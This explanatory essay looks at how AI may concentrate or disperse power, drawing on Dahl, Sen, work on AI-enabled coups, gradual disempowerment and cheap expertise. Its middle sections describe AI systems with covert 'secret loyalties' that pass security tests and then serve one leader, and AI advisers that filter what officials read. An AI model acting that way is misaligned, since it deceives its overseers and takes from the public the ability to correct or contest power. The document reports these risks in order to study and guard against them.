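# How AI development shifts the distribution of power: accountability, capacity and access

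## Five criteria for judging a shift in power

The distribution of power in a society is how the ability to get things done, and to get other people to do what one wants, is divided among citizens, firms, public bodies and officials. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects that distribution because AI systems now do work, such as drafting, research, monitoring and persuasion, that used to require people and therefore money. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about the direction of the change. Some expect AI to concentrate power among the owners of the strongest systems. Others expect cheap tools to give ordinary people and small organisations abilities that only large organisations used to have.

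Neither concentrated nor wide access to AI is automatically safe, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might lead to catastrophe. The consequences depend on accountability, whether people can contest decisions, institutional constraints and who holds authority in practice. Five criteria recur in the debate: power, capacity, accountability, access and agency. Writers on AI tend to use these words loosely, sometimes interchangeably, but each has a fairly exact meaning in the field it comes from.

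### Power

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance of realising one's own will in a social action "even against the resistance of others" who take part in it (as translated on Who Rules America?, a website about the sociology of power). *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, made power measurable in principle by defining A's power over B as the degree to which A can make B do things that B would not otherwise do. A policeman who turns traffic left at a junction where most of it would go straight on has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep right does not, because they were already keeping right.

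Dahl measures A's power over B as M = p1 − p2, where p1 is the probability that B does something if A acts, and p2 is the probability that B does it if A does nothing. Suppose a student named Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and the chance rises to 99% when a professor threatens to fail Jones. The professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the threat made no difference, M would be zero. Dahl added that A's attempt has to come before B's response. This condition matters because a company president whose staff obey every new policy at once may only be announcing what the head of sales had already proposed.

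Dahl and colleagues later looked for a ruling elite in New Haven by checking whose preferences prevailed on the main disputed issues. Different groups won on different issues, so the researchers concluded that the city had no such elite. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that this approach misses every dispute that never reaches a decision, including grievances that people with power keep from being heard. The political theorist Steven Lukes went further, arguing that the powerful may get their way most securely by shaping what other people want, so that no grievance forms.

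AI can serve any of these ends. A company may use it to win a case, and a ministry may use it to sort complaints so that some never reach an official. Influence over what people want is the hardest to establish, because when nobody objects, an observer cannot easily tell consent from successful manipulation. The political scientist James Scott doubted that the manipulation goes very deep. He argued from evidence on slavery, serfdom and prisons that subordinate people mostly feign consent in public and dissent in private.

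Weber, Dahl and Lukes all wrote about "power over", the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, or to prevail against their resistance. "Power to" is the ability to bring about an outcome oneself, whether or not anyone resists. A village that digs its own well gains the power to draw water but no power over anybody. People who are hopeful about AI usually point to gains in "power to", and people who fear it point to shifts in "power over", so each side can be right on its own evidence without answering the other.

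### Capacity and access

Capacity is what a person, organisation or state can carry out in practice with its staff, money, tools and knowledge. Legal authority does not guarantee it. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of the literature on how far states control the AI they depend on, notes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. It also gives the example of a state that wants to move a public service to another cloud provider, a company that rents out computing. The state has clear jurisdiction but may be unable to switch in practice, because its staff may have to rewrite applications for the new provider's interface, transfer large datasets, replace the systems that check users' identities and learn the new tools, all without interrupting the service.

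Capacity also differs from "power to", which concerns a particular outcome. An advice centre can have the capacity to write fifty letters a month, but a judge decides whether its clients keep their homes.

*A Theory of Access* (Ribot and Peluso, 2003), which draws on the study of forests and land, defines access as the ability to benefit from things and property as the right to benefit from them. A villager with the right to make charcoal may earn little from it without capital, transport or a buyer, while a trader with no title to the forest profits. Besides legal rights, the ability to benefit can rest on technology, capital, markets, labour, knowledge, authority, social identity and personal connections (Hansen, Myers and Chhotray, *Access revisited*).

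In debates about AI, "access" usually has a narrower meaning: being able to use an AI system on whatever terms its supplier sets. This meaning is useful because it lets us say that a person has access to AI but gets nothing out of it, and then ask why. Ribot and Peluso's distinction between controlling access and maintaining it applies unchanged. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls access by deciding who may use the model and for what. Its customers maintain their access by paying and keeping to the terms, and they can lose it.

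### Accountability

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), called accountability one of those "golden concepts that no one can be against", and complained that people had attached so many good intentions to it that it was useless for analysis. Bovens defined it narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or in some cases a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

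Under this definition, publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. An AI developer that issues a long account of its safety tests is transparent, but it is accountable only if a specific body can question the account and make the developer face consequences for a poor answer. Consultation is not accountability either, because it gathers views before a decision, whereas a forum judges conduct afterwards. The consequences can be informal. Bovens avoided the word "sanction" partly because ombudsmen often obtain redress without any power to punish, and counted a ruined public reputation as a consequence. Consequences must be possible, but the forum need not ever impose them.

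A forum needs capacity of its own to hold others to account. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* includes a definition by Olsen (2015) that covers building and using the capability to sanction bad conduct. If a court has the right to question everyone but only enough staff to question a fifth of them, it provides a fifth of the accountability that its legal powers suggest, or less if the people it won't question know that in advance.

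### Agency and conversion factors

Agency is the ability to choose one's own goals and act on them with some effect. Development economists' use of the idea comes largely from Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher. His *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, the published version of lectures from 1984, treats well-being and agency as two ways of looking at a person, neither of which fully accounts for the other. Someone who gives up a promising career to campaign for global justice may be worse off and still be exercising agency. Conversely, an AI service that quietly renews a person's benefits claim may leave them better off without their having chosen or done anything. In Sen's terms, that person is a patient, on whom others act, rather than an agent, who acts and brings about change (Hicks, 2004, *Inequalities, Agency, and Well-being*).

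Conversion factors are the conditions that let a person turn a resource into the ability to do something with it. The standard illustration, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), is a bicycle. How much mobility it gives depends on whether the owner has learned to ride (a personal factor), whether local custom lets women cycle (a social factor) and whether there are decent roads (an environmental factor). Formal rights also depend on conversion factors. A citizen who has no transport and whose polling station is 200 kilometres away cannot use the right to vote.

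For AI, the likely conversion factors include the skill to state a problem well and notice a wrong answer, the time to act on a right one, money, and legal standing. Finding out which matter most requires evidence other than users' reported satisfaction, because people in bad circumstances often stop wanting what they do not expect to get. Sen stressed this problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains under the name "adaptive preferences".

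### Democratic capacity

Democratic capacity is a public's ability to learn what is happening, deliberate, decide and have its decisions carried out. All five criteria contribute to it at different points. A public learns what is happening largely because powerful people have to explain themselves to someone, and increasingly because citizens and journalists have tools that can process what those people disclose. To deliberate, citizens need agency and limits on anyone's power to fix the agenda in advance. Carrying out decisions takes capacity in the basic sense of officials, budgets and computers.

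Strength in one part of democratic capacity does not make up for weakness in another. Public deliberation is of little use if ministries cannot carry out what the public decides, and an efficient ministry does not help self-government if nobody can question it. Democratic capacity also includes abilities that exist only when people exercise them together, such as political assembly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these collective capabilities. AI assistants may help a million citizens each understand the tax code better and still leave them without an institution through which to change it.

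Tran's review adds a further requirement, the ability to change course. Evidence that a policy has failed must reach a body with the authority to demand a correction, and a workable alternative must still exist when it does. The state that cannot leave its cloud provider may meet the first condition but fails the second. The most extreme case is what some writers call extreme power concentration, a lasting situation in which a very small group makes the important decisions and nobody can contest them.

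### An invented case: a landlord and its tenants

This case and its figures are invented. A landlord company files 100 claims a month for unpaid rent, each against a different household. A tenants' group has enough volunteers to answer 10 of them. The court has enough staff to handle 110 papers a month. Then both sides start using the same AI system to draft their papers, and each produces five times as many. The table also gives the figures if only the landlord uses AI.

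| | Before AI | AI for the landlord only | AI for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a month | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Answers a month | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Claims for each answer | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Claims without an answer | 90 | 490 | 450 |
| Papers reaching the court | 110 | 510 | 550 |

The tenants' group has made a large absolute gain, meaning that it can do much more than before. It has made no relative gain, meaning that its position against the other side has not improved. There are still ten claims for each answer, and the gap between claims and answers has grown from 90 to 450.

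Whether absolute or relative gains matter more depends on the activity. A person who uses AI to understand a medical letter keeps the whole benefit, however other people use it. In a lawsuit, an election or a job market, rivals' gains reduce the value of one's own. Hicks imagines a society in which the incomes of the upper half double while a poor man, Lazarus, keeps exactly what he had. The richer people now wear a new kind of jacket. Lazarus can still afford only the old kind, so he looks shabby at a job interview and does not get the job, even though his absolute position has not changed.

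The case is a success on access, because both sides use the same system on the same terms. It also succeeds on capacity for the two parties, but the court has five times its old workload and no more staff. If the court takes every paper in turn, its backlog grows by 440 papers a month.

Power here means both power to act and power over others. The group's power to contest claims has grown fivefold, and 40 more households a month have someone to answer for them. If the landlord's chance of success depends on whether a household answers, its power over each household it sues has not changed by Dahl's measure, because one household in ten still has an answer filed for it. But the landlord now exercises that power over 500 households a month, and 360 more than before have no defence.

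Whether AI makes the landlord less accountable depends on a rule of court procedure. If a claim succeeds by default when nobody answers it, the landlord wins 450 cases a month without a judge asking a single question, and AI has made the company less accountable. If no household has to leave until a judge has read the file, the backlog delays the landlord, and tenants stay in their homes for months because the court cannot reach their cases. The technology and the figures are the same in both scenarios, so the rule works as a social conversion factor that decides which side gains from the large number of filings.

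The effect on agency is harder to judge. The 50 households that can now contest a claim have more agency, but the group spends all its new capacity replying to a list that the landlord draws up. If its members would rather have campaigned for repairs, AI has brought them no closer to doing so. Democratic capacity has probably fallen, because the legislature that passed the tenancy law expected judges to hear the cases, and judges can no longer hear most of them.

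So whether the event is an improvement, a deterioration or neither depends on the criterion and on the comparison. Compared with the past, access to AI has not improved the tenants' relative position. But if the landlord was going to adopt AI anyway, the right comparison is with the middle column, and access has cut the number of claims per answer from 50 to 10. People arguing about whether wider access "works" often switch between these two comparisons. The figures also assume that AI multiplies both sides' output equally. The landlord will eventually run out of tenants to sue, which would let the group catch up, and the volunteers may lack the time to check 50 drafts, which would make the group fall behind.

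### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approach to measuring such shifts across a whole society. Following Dahl, it treats power as a relation between two actors, A and B. A's bases are the resources that A could draw on, such as money, data or legal authority, and A's means are the ways A uses those resources to influence B. The scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect, and the degree is how much A can change the probability of each. The index also includes the cost to A of exerting influence, the cost to B, and the domain, which is the number of actors subject to A.

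They would first apply this to academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Technology companies, for example, have money and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models). Their means of using these include hiring professors and funding university research, and the scope of their influence includes what academics choose to study. Influence also runs the other way. Universities train the companies' researchers, civil society groups audit AI systems and go to court over them, and governments legislate.

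The cost dimensions are the most useful for analysing AI, because so much of what AI does is make things cheaper. In the landlord's case, the fall in the cost of filing a claim explains why there are suddenly 500. But Kim and colleagues describe B's cost in one place as the cost of complying with A and in another as the cost of refusing. For a tenant, complying means losing a home and refusing means answering a claim, and AI lowers only the cost of refusing.

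The index is a design and has no scores yet. It covers the first of the ten steps that the standard handbook on composite indicators recommends. Kim and colleagues propose choosing the groups, indicators and data by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers stabilise. Their preliminary judgement, based on trends rather than measurement, is that the largest disparities lie between the technology sector and everyone else, with the technology sector gaining. One trend they cite is the wide availability of highly capable models. Other people take this as evidence that power is spreading, and Kim and colleagues do not explain why it should be evidence that technology companies are gaining power.

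Two related schemes make different choices about what to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents an index that does have pilot results, but it rates AI producers on how much the people affected by their systems can shape them, and does not trace who has power over whom. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) counts some AI systems as actors alongside people, the state and enterprises, and sorts power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. It claims only that such systems function as actors, not that they are persons. Kim and colleagues count only human groups, which is safer for questions of accountability because Bovens's definition requires an actor who can owe an explanation and face consequences for a bad one.

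The case for an index is that people notice numbers. The Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, drew policymakers' attention beyond economic growth. Dahl gave an older argument against a single number for power. In his example, a professor can get ten students to attend a Friday examination when they would rather leave town, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near the professor's office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought we couldn't say who has more power, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of behaviour affected, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale. Kim and colleagues accept much of this, and propose a profile for each pair of actors alongside any summary. Tran's warning also applies to the five criteria: an index in which technical capability can make up for missing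 accountability hides the difference between them.

Shifts in power can be compared without reducing them to a single number. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of Sen's approach in which four people weight literacy against health at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth. They will not agree on an index, but all of them must prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health, because none of them values literacy more. The same reasoning applies to the landlord case. AI for both sides is better for the tenants than AI for the landlord alone on access, capacity, power and agency. It adds 40 papers a month to the court's 510, but most weightings will still favour it. There is no such agreement when the comparison is with the world before AI, because someone who cares most about 40 more households getting a defence will disagree with someone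 who cares most about whether a judge reads the file.

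## The view that AI concentrates power by making people less necessary

Everyone who has held power on a large scale has depended on other people to exercise it. A general needs soldiers, a minister needs officials and a factory owner needs workers, and any of these people can refuse, resign, talk to a journalist or work slowly. Researchers who expect AI to concentrate power argue that AI systems will do enough of this work to end that dependence. Laws and constitutions would still exist, but the people who help enforce them by refusing illegal orders would no longer be in jobs where they could refuse.

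Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always had to bargain with their populations, however unequally, because the state's monopoly on force depended on human soldiers, police and officials, and on taxes on what people earn and produce. If autonomous weapons replace the soldiers and police, software does the officials' work and data centres generate the revenue, rulers may no longer need to bargain. The title comes from James Madison, who doubted that written limits on power would hold by themselves. Ball works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but wrote in a personal capacity.

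### The arithmetic of refusal

*Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a post by a researcher at EuroSafeAI, a group that works on this problem, describes the need for many people to cooperate as an obstacle to concentrating power, one that societies inherited and never designed. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a plan fails unless all n people it needs go along with it, each independently with probability p. The plan then succeeds with probability p^n. If p is 0.95, a plan that needs 100 people succeeds 0.6% of the time, and one that needs five succeeds 77% of the time. For the larger plan to have an even chance, each person would have to be 99.3% likely to go along.

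The 0.6% figure rests on the strong assumption that people decide independently. People in a real coup watch each other, and an officer who thinks everyone else will join has good reason to join too, which is why political scientists model coups as coordination games. In the extreme case, where all 100 do whatever the first one does, the plan succeeds 95% of the time however many people it needs. The calculation also assumes that the organiser can't replace anyone. An organiser who needs any 100 of 110 candidates succeeds 98% of the time at the same 95% compliance rate. The 0.6% figure therefore suits a secret plan, which one unwilling person can expose, but overstates the difficulty of an open one, where a leader can dismiss a reluctant official and appoint another.

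AI changes the chance that each worker refuses an order (p) as well as the number of workers needed (n). Copies of one model will probably respond to the same order in much the same way, so whether a thousand AI clerks comply may depend on a single decision about how to train them. If the model always obeys its operator, no copy will refuse. If its developer has trained it to follow the law, every copy might refuse an illegal order at once, which would be a stronger check than a hundred nervous officials.

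### From automation to political power

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes this argument at length in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to tackle pressing problems. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders of organisations this large have to persuade their staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable, but a small group with enough AI labour would not. Some groups would gain more than others, because companies already use some models that they have not released, and they may restrict the best ones further as capabilities become more dangerous. Inside each organisation, AI could replace managers as well as clerks, until very few people direct all of its work.

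The same automation would move income from workers to owners of capital. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* accepts the usual objection that earlier technologies created new jobs, but argues that those technologies mostly complemented people, whereas AI companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people at everything. It puts labour's share of GDP at about 55% today. Competition among AI developers would not protect that share, because if it lowered their prices, the gain would go to chipmakers or businesses that use AI, which capital owners also own.

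The power described so far is mostly the power to do things. Hadshar thinks political power over others needs a separate explanation, because the people who are powerful now will fight to keep their position. She describes three routes to it, which could reinforce one another: power grabs, economic forces, and interference with what people can know.

The economic route begins with governments' self-interest. Healthy and contented people work more, pay more tax and rebel less, which gives governments a selfish reason to look after them. If AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but events could move too fast for a vote every few years to have much influence. The closest existing comparison, made in the EuroSafeAI post, is with rentier states. These are mostly oil producers that can fund themselves without taxing their people's work, and they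 usually have poor political records.

A company might also outgrow the rest of the economy. 80,000 Hours puts every company's current earnings below 1% of world GDP. To use invented growth rates, a company that started at 1% and grew by 50% a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3%, would account for half of all output in a little over 12 years and 99% in about 24. It would have to keep growing that much faster throughout, despite competitors, regulators and shortages of everything AI can't make. Hadshar calls the economic routes quite speculative, and this one looks the weakest of them.

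In her third route, the public becomes less able to notice any of this and organise against it. Companies and governments have reasons to hide what their systems can do, and developments may move too quickly for anyone without the best AI to follow. AI systems may give advice that favours the companies that built them, whether or not anybody intended it. Powerful people could also run personalised persuasion campaigns on individual legislators. Hadshar says this route is the least studied and that people's defences against persuasion may be good. But the EuroSafeAI post cites a UK government study in which AI models in ordinary chats were more persuasive than expert canvassers.

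An invented scenario in the profile combines the routes. A company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029, and the US government merges the country's AI projects under a council on which Apex holds three of nine seats. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models, which run on Apex systems, predict that China will overtake the United States, and the president drops the attempt. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize the council outright but have no need to, because their systems already draft most proposals and filter what the other members read. Lukes argued that the powerful may get their way by preventing grievances from forming. His argument fits this case better than Dahl's measure, because the president's change of mind looks like a response to evidence.

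### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

The most detailed work on power grabs is *AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025). They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in the skills most useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think, for three reasons, that such systems would make coups possible even in mature democracies, where coups are very rare today.

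Even a dictator now relies on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, but AI workers could be loyal to a single leader. A head of state might push for military systems that put the leader's orders above the law, and rivalry with other countries might lead the armed forces to adopt them too early. Loyal systems in civilian offices could help the same leader with surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents. After a coup, strikes would have less effect because AI could do the strikers' work, and the leader could replace even the supporters who had helped.

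A second danger is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users and the law but covertly serves one person or group. Davidson and colleagues think the heads of AI projects pose the greatest risk here. A chief executive who had already replaced staff with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would then design its successors. Military robots with this loyalty might pass every security test and carry out a coup after deployment. In the arithmetic above, n would fall to one without the armed forces knowing.

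Their remaining reason is exclusive access. A few officials or executives might be the only people with AI capable of superhuman planning, persuasion or hacking, and could use it to increase their power until they could stage a coup. Hadshar adds in a profile for 80,000 Hours that a country or company far ahead in hacking could disable other people's military AI or take control of it.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the strongest ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single developer's hidden instructions reach all of them. These measures would restore something like the old need for other people's agreement.

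It is less clear how much AI would help with a coup than with keeping power afterwards. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken power without any technological advantage, by persuading other forces not to intervene. Rulers who come to power this way still need officials to govern and workers to tax. AI that removes those needs would make a regime harder to dislodge, even if it did not help the regime take power.

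### Drift without a seizure of power

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting it. They argue that people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with human interests in two ways. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other works without anyone intending it, because these systems need human participation to function and so have to serve people to some extent. For example, a company that cannot find workers has to offer better conditions, whatever its directors think of the workers.

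As AI replaces human labour and thinking, institutions depend less on the people they are supposed to serve, and those people's votes and purchases carry less weight. Where an institution rewards something that people don't want, AI systems may pursue it more aggressively than human staff would. Losses of influence in one area then cause losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters economic and political behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

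In a hypothetical example, a benefits office automates its decisions to clear a backlog, a newspaper automates its reporting to survive, and a political party automates its policy research because its rivals have. Each choice is defensible, but afterwards fewer officials see the hard cases, fewer reporters ask about them, and fewer party workers hear from the people affected. An audit for secret loyalties would find none in these systems, and a law against coups would not apply.

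*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh (2025), noting that such accounts assume, openly or implicitly, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. The assumption matters because slow change leaves time to respond. A legislature that still answers to voters can tax AI companies or require a human official to decide certain cases. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that losing influence also weakens people's means of regaining it, but whether that happens faster than voters and legislators react is an empirical question. Their argument is strongest where competition penalises whoever slows down first.

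### What counts as extreme

According to Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, extreme AI-driven power concentration has three parts. AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire economic, political, military or ideological power. The actor or group uses that power to "severely disempower a majority of people". The arrangement becomes entrenched, so that others cannot meaningfully contest or reverse it.

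A company that grows immensely rich from AI but still obeys courts and elected governments meets only the first condition. A dictator who uses AI to take over a country but loses a war five years later does not meet the third. Gradual disempowerment does not meet the first condition if no group gains control, even if people have little influence left. It can still lead to extreme concentration if somebody comes to own or direct the institutions that no longer need the public. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a small number of people coming to control the decisions that matter "de facto", which could happen without anyone abolishing elections.

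AI makes the biggest difference to entrenchment. Stead and Hobbs point out that leaders used to depend on a coalition of generals, security chiefs and senior officials who could remove them. Ordinary people had leverage because others needed their labour, spending, military service and cooperation with government. Rival countries could defeat a regime, and a leader's death could change its values. AI could weaken all these checks, for example if systems trained on a leader's values kept enforcing them after the leader died.

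Nobody can confirm that an order is irreversible until people have tried and failed to reverse it, and by then the finding is of little use. Anyone using the definition as a warning has to watch the mechanisms instead, such as whether soldiers can still refuse to obey and whether a rival could still catch up.

### One estimate of the odds

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Forethought's newsletter published this and other probabilities in November 2026. The author, who posted them on the forum LessWrong under the username nonplus, presents them as personal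 estimates, so they are not Forethought's collective forecast.

The estimate assumes that both conditions hold. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of that would get about 11.5% from these scenarios, plus whatever chance they see of a similar outcome if either condition fails. The estimate also excludes worlds in which AI systems take power for themselves.

More than half of the 23% involves heads of government. The two routes that contribute most are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and the leader of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that rely on an AI company leader alone add up to about 8%. nonplus says this figure is low mainly because the company's own government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A president or prime minister already controls the army and police that a company would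 have to get past.

The estimates combine gut judgements with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut judgements, and nonplus gives wide ranges. Splitting a judgement into parts can expose a mistake, such as a total smaller than one of its parts, but it can't supply missing evidence. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes the general objection, though about existential-risk forecasts and not these figures. It supports quantitative forecasting in other fields, but argues that nobody has validated a method for this kind of forecast, so precise numbers give vague intuitions unearned authority.

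That objection seems right about the 23%, which should not decide a policy. It does less to weaken the case for worrying more about heads of government than about executives, because readers can assess the reason without accepting any number. The field is also small. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, co-wrote the work on coups and commented on a draft of Stead and Hobbs's essay, so agreement among these works is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

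### Could rivals or governments stop a leader?

Hadshar gives several reasons why power might stay distributed by default. AI may reach a ceiling in the abilities that matter most for seizing power. The feedback loop from AI doing AI research may be weak, so nobody gets far ahead. Voters, courts, journalists and companies may defend their positions successfully. If people distrust AI systems, would-be usurpers may fear the AI will turn on them. Competition may also keep giving consumers better models.

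One of these reasons, a low ceiling, now looks less likely. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that AI systems can find a huge range of vulnerabilities in important software, and hacking is one of the abilities on Davidson and colleagues' list. Competition has held up better as a reason. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable.

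Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that this balance would survive if AI greatly sped up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then represent much more progress. As an illustration, if research ran ten times faster for everyone, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old speed. The rivals' systems might then be useless against the leader's, and police and armed forces would have to rely on the leading company for protection against its own AI. If the company had trained its systems to obey the chief executive, the AI systems working for the government would secretly serve the chief executive instead. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military.

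This challenges nonplus's main reason for thinking company takeovers unlikely. A government can stop a company only if it sees the danger while it still has an advantage, and officials see little when a company uses its best model only internally. One objection to Cotra is that a company needs electricity, chips and buildings, which the state could seize or cut off, and superhuman research does not immediately produce an army. How long the government's advantage lasts depends on how fast AI progress turns into physical power, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

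Cotra's remedies aim to preserve the advantage. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Internal controls would stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training, and a third party would have to verify both requirements. She is less hopeful about keeping several companies level, because a tighter race leaves each less time for safety work. Interviewed by Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government access to the best systems.

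Leaders of AI companies say they recognise the danger. *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, a News International article that relies on reporting by The Information, describes an internal OpenAI briefing in which Altman, the chief executive, said it would be "terrible" if one company used self-improving AI to shut out its competitors. He reportedly favours international oversight. He also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors, so the company is still competing despite his disapproval of that outcome.

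A reader of Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that a government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, giving the executive branch control over how they train their models and when they release them. That would prevent a company from overpowering the state, but it would also give a head of government control of both the army and the strongest AI. This is close to the alliance that nonplus ranks as one of the two largest risks.

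## The view that wide access disperses power

Hadshar, Cotra and nonplus focus mainly on who directs the strongest AI systems. Other writers look at what ordinary people can do with the systems already on their phones. A person who doubted a doctor, a builder or a minister used to have to pay somebody with similar training or take the answer on trust. These writers argue that if AI gives a competent second opinion for almost nothing, people can check the experts, firms and officials they depend on, argue with them and sometimes do without them.

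### How cheap expertise would shift power

Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, explains that expertise earns a premium only when a task requires it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but the median US controller earned $132,250 in 2022 and the median crossing guard $33,380, because a controller needs years of training and a crossing guard in most states needs none.

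The scarcity of expertise gives experts influence as well as income. The economist Lionel Page calls this "intellectual market power". Experts can win attention and status for weak claims that their audience finds too hard to assess. The main example in Page (2026), *Power to the laypeople!*, is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19. One of Raoult's early studies excluded several treated patients with poor outcomes from the final analysis, and another had no control group. Few laypeople could have spotted these flaws in 2020. Now they can ask a chatbot, and Page got a clear answer in plain English when he did so.

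The example is a little too easy, because a chatbot in 2026 can draw on years of trials that nobody had in March 2020. An assistant at that time could not have determined whether the drug worked, but it could have pointed out the missing control group, which would have been a good reason for doubt.

Consumers are in a similar position with firms. In *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (Page, 2026), a journalist subscribes to a newspaper online, finds that cancelling requires a phone call, and keeps paying until a thief steals the credit card. Page also cites a study of 48,154 visitors to software companies' websites, in which at most 0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for at least a second. Firms profit from this inattention, and some deliberately make their contracts harder to compare. An AI assistant could read the terms and conditions that people find too boring to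 read.

Easier checking can also help people who never check anything. In an invented example, a company adds an unjustified $40 fee to 1,000 bills. Customers who dispute the fee do not pay it, and each dispute costs the company $500 in staff time. If 2% of customers object, the company collects $39,200, spends $10,000 on disputes and keeps $29,200. If AI makes objecting easier and 10% do it, the company collects $36,000, spends $50,000 and loses $14,000. The fee loses money once more than about 7.4% of customers object, and a sensible company would then drop it for everyone. But if the company also uses AI, and a dispute now costs it $20, the fee makes money until two-thirds of customers object. The gain to consumers depends on how far AI also lowers the company's costs.

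*AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) extends the same reasoning to politics. Citizens could have AI agents compare a politician's statement with the evidence and with the politician's earlier statements, and politicians who expect an instant check may make fewer dubious claims. In Brazil in 2016, activists launched a project whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and makes the results public. Such software still depends on somebody recording the claims and letting outsiders see them, and a suspicious claim has little effect on a politician unless voters, prosecutors or parliament act on it.

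Page's best evidence is an experiment with about 3,000 people, in which researching political questions with AI improved their knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. This is reassuring about accuracy but weak evidence that power is shifting, since people could already search.

### Which people gain

Autor is more cautious than Page about who benefits. He argues that computers made hierarchies steeper, because information is only an input to decisions, and the people who make decisions are mostly highly educated professionals. Computers made those professionals more productive and automated the clerical and factory jobs in the middle of the wage scale. People had expected computers, like AI, to flatten hierarchies. In 2005, for example, the technology investor Marc Andreessen marvelled that a 14-year-old in Romania or Vietnam had all the information and tools needed to apply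 knowledge freely.

Autor thinks AI could reverse this because it can support judgement as well as supply information. Workers without elite credentials could take on some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and software engineers, but only if they have basic training in the field. For example, an electrician can learn to replace a fuse box from an online video, but an amateur who follows the same video risks a shock or a fire if the wiring looks different.

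This limit applies more to doing a job than to checking one, which is why Page can be more optimistic. A person can ask whether a study had a control group without being able to run the study, though acting on the answer may still take training, money or legal permission. Autor's example of sharing expert work is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with a further degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Information technology helped, but the occupation exists because its founders created training programmes, set up certification and won changes to the rules on medical practice despite opposition from the doctors' lobby.

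The larger difficulty is that most laypeople also earn their living from some kind of expertise. London's taxi drivers spent years memorising the city's streets, and navigation apps made that knowledge nearly worthless while helping everybody else find their way. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Autor's point that when technology automates a task, the expertise people had invested in it usually loses its market value. If this happened across the economy, people would get excellent advice as consumers but lose their bargaining power as workers. Autor describes that future as one in which labour is disposable and most of the wealth goes to the owners of AI patents. This is close to the outcome Ball and Hadshar fear, and cheap expertise would have helped cause it.

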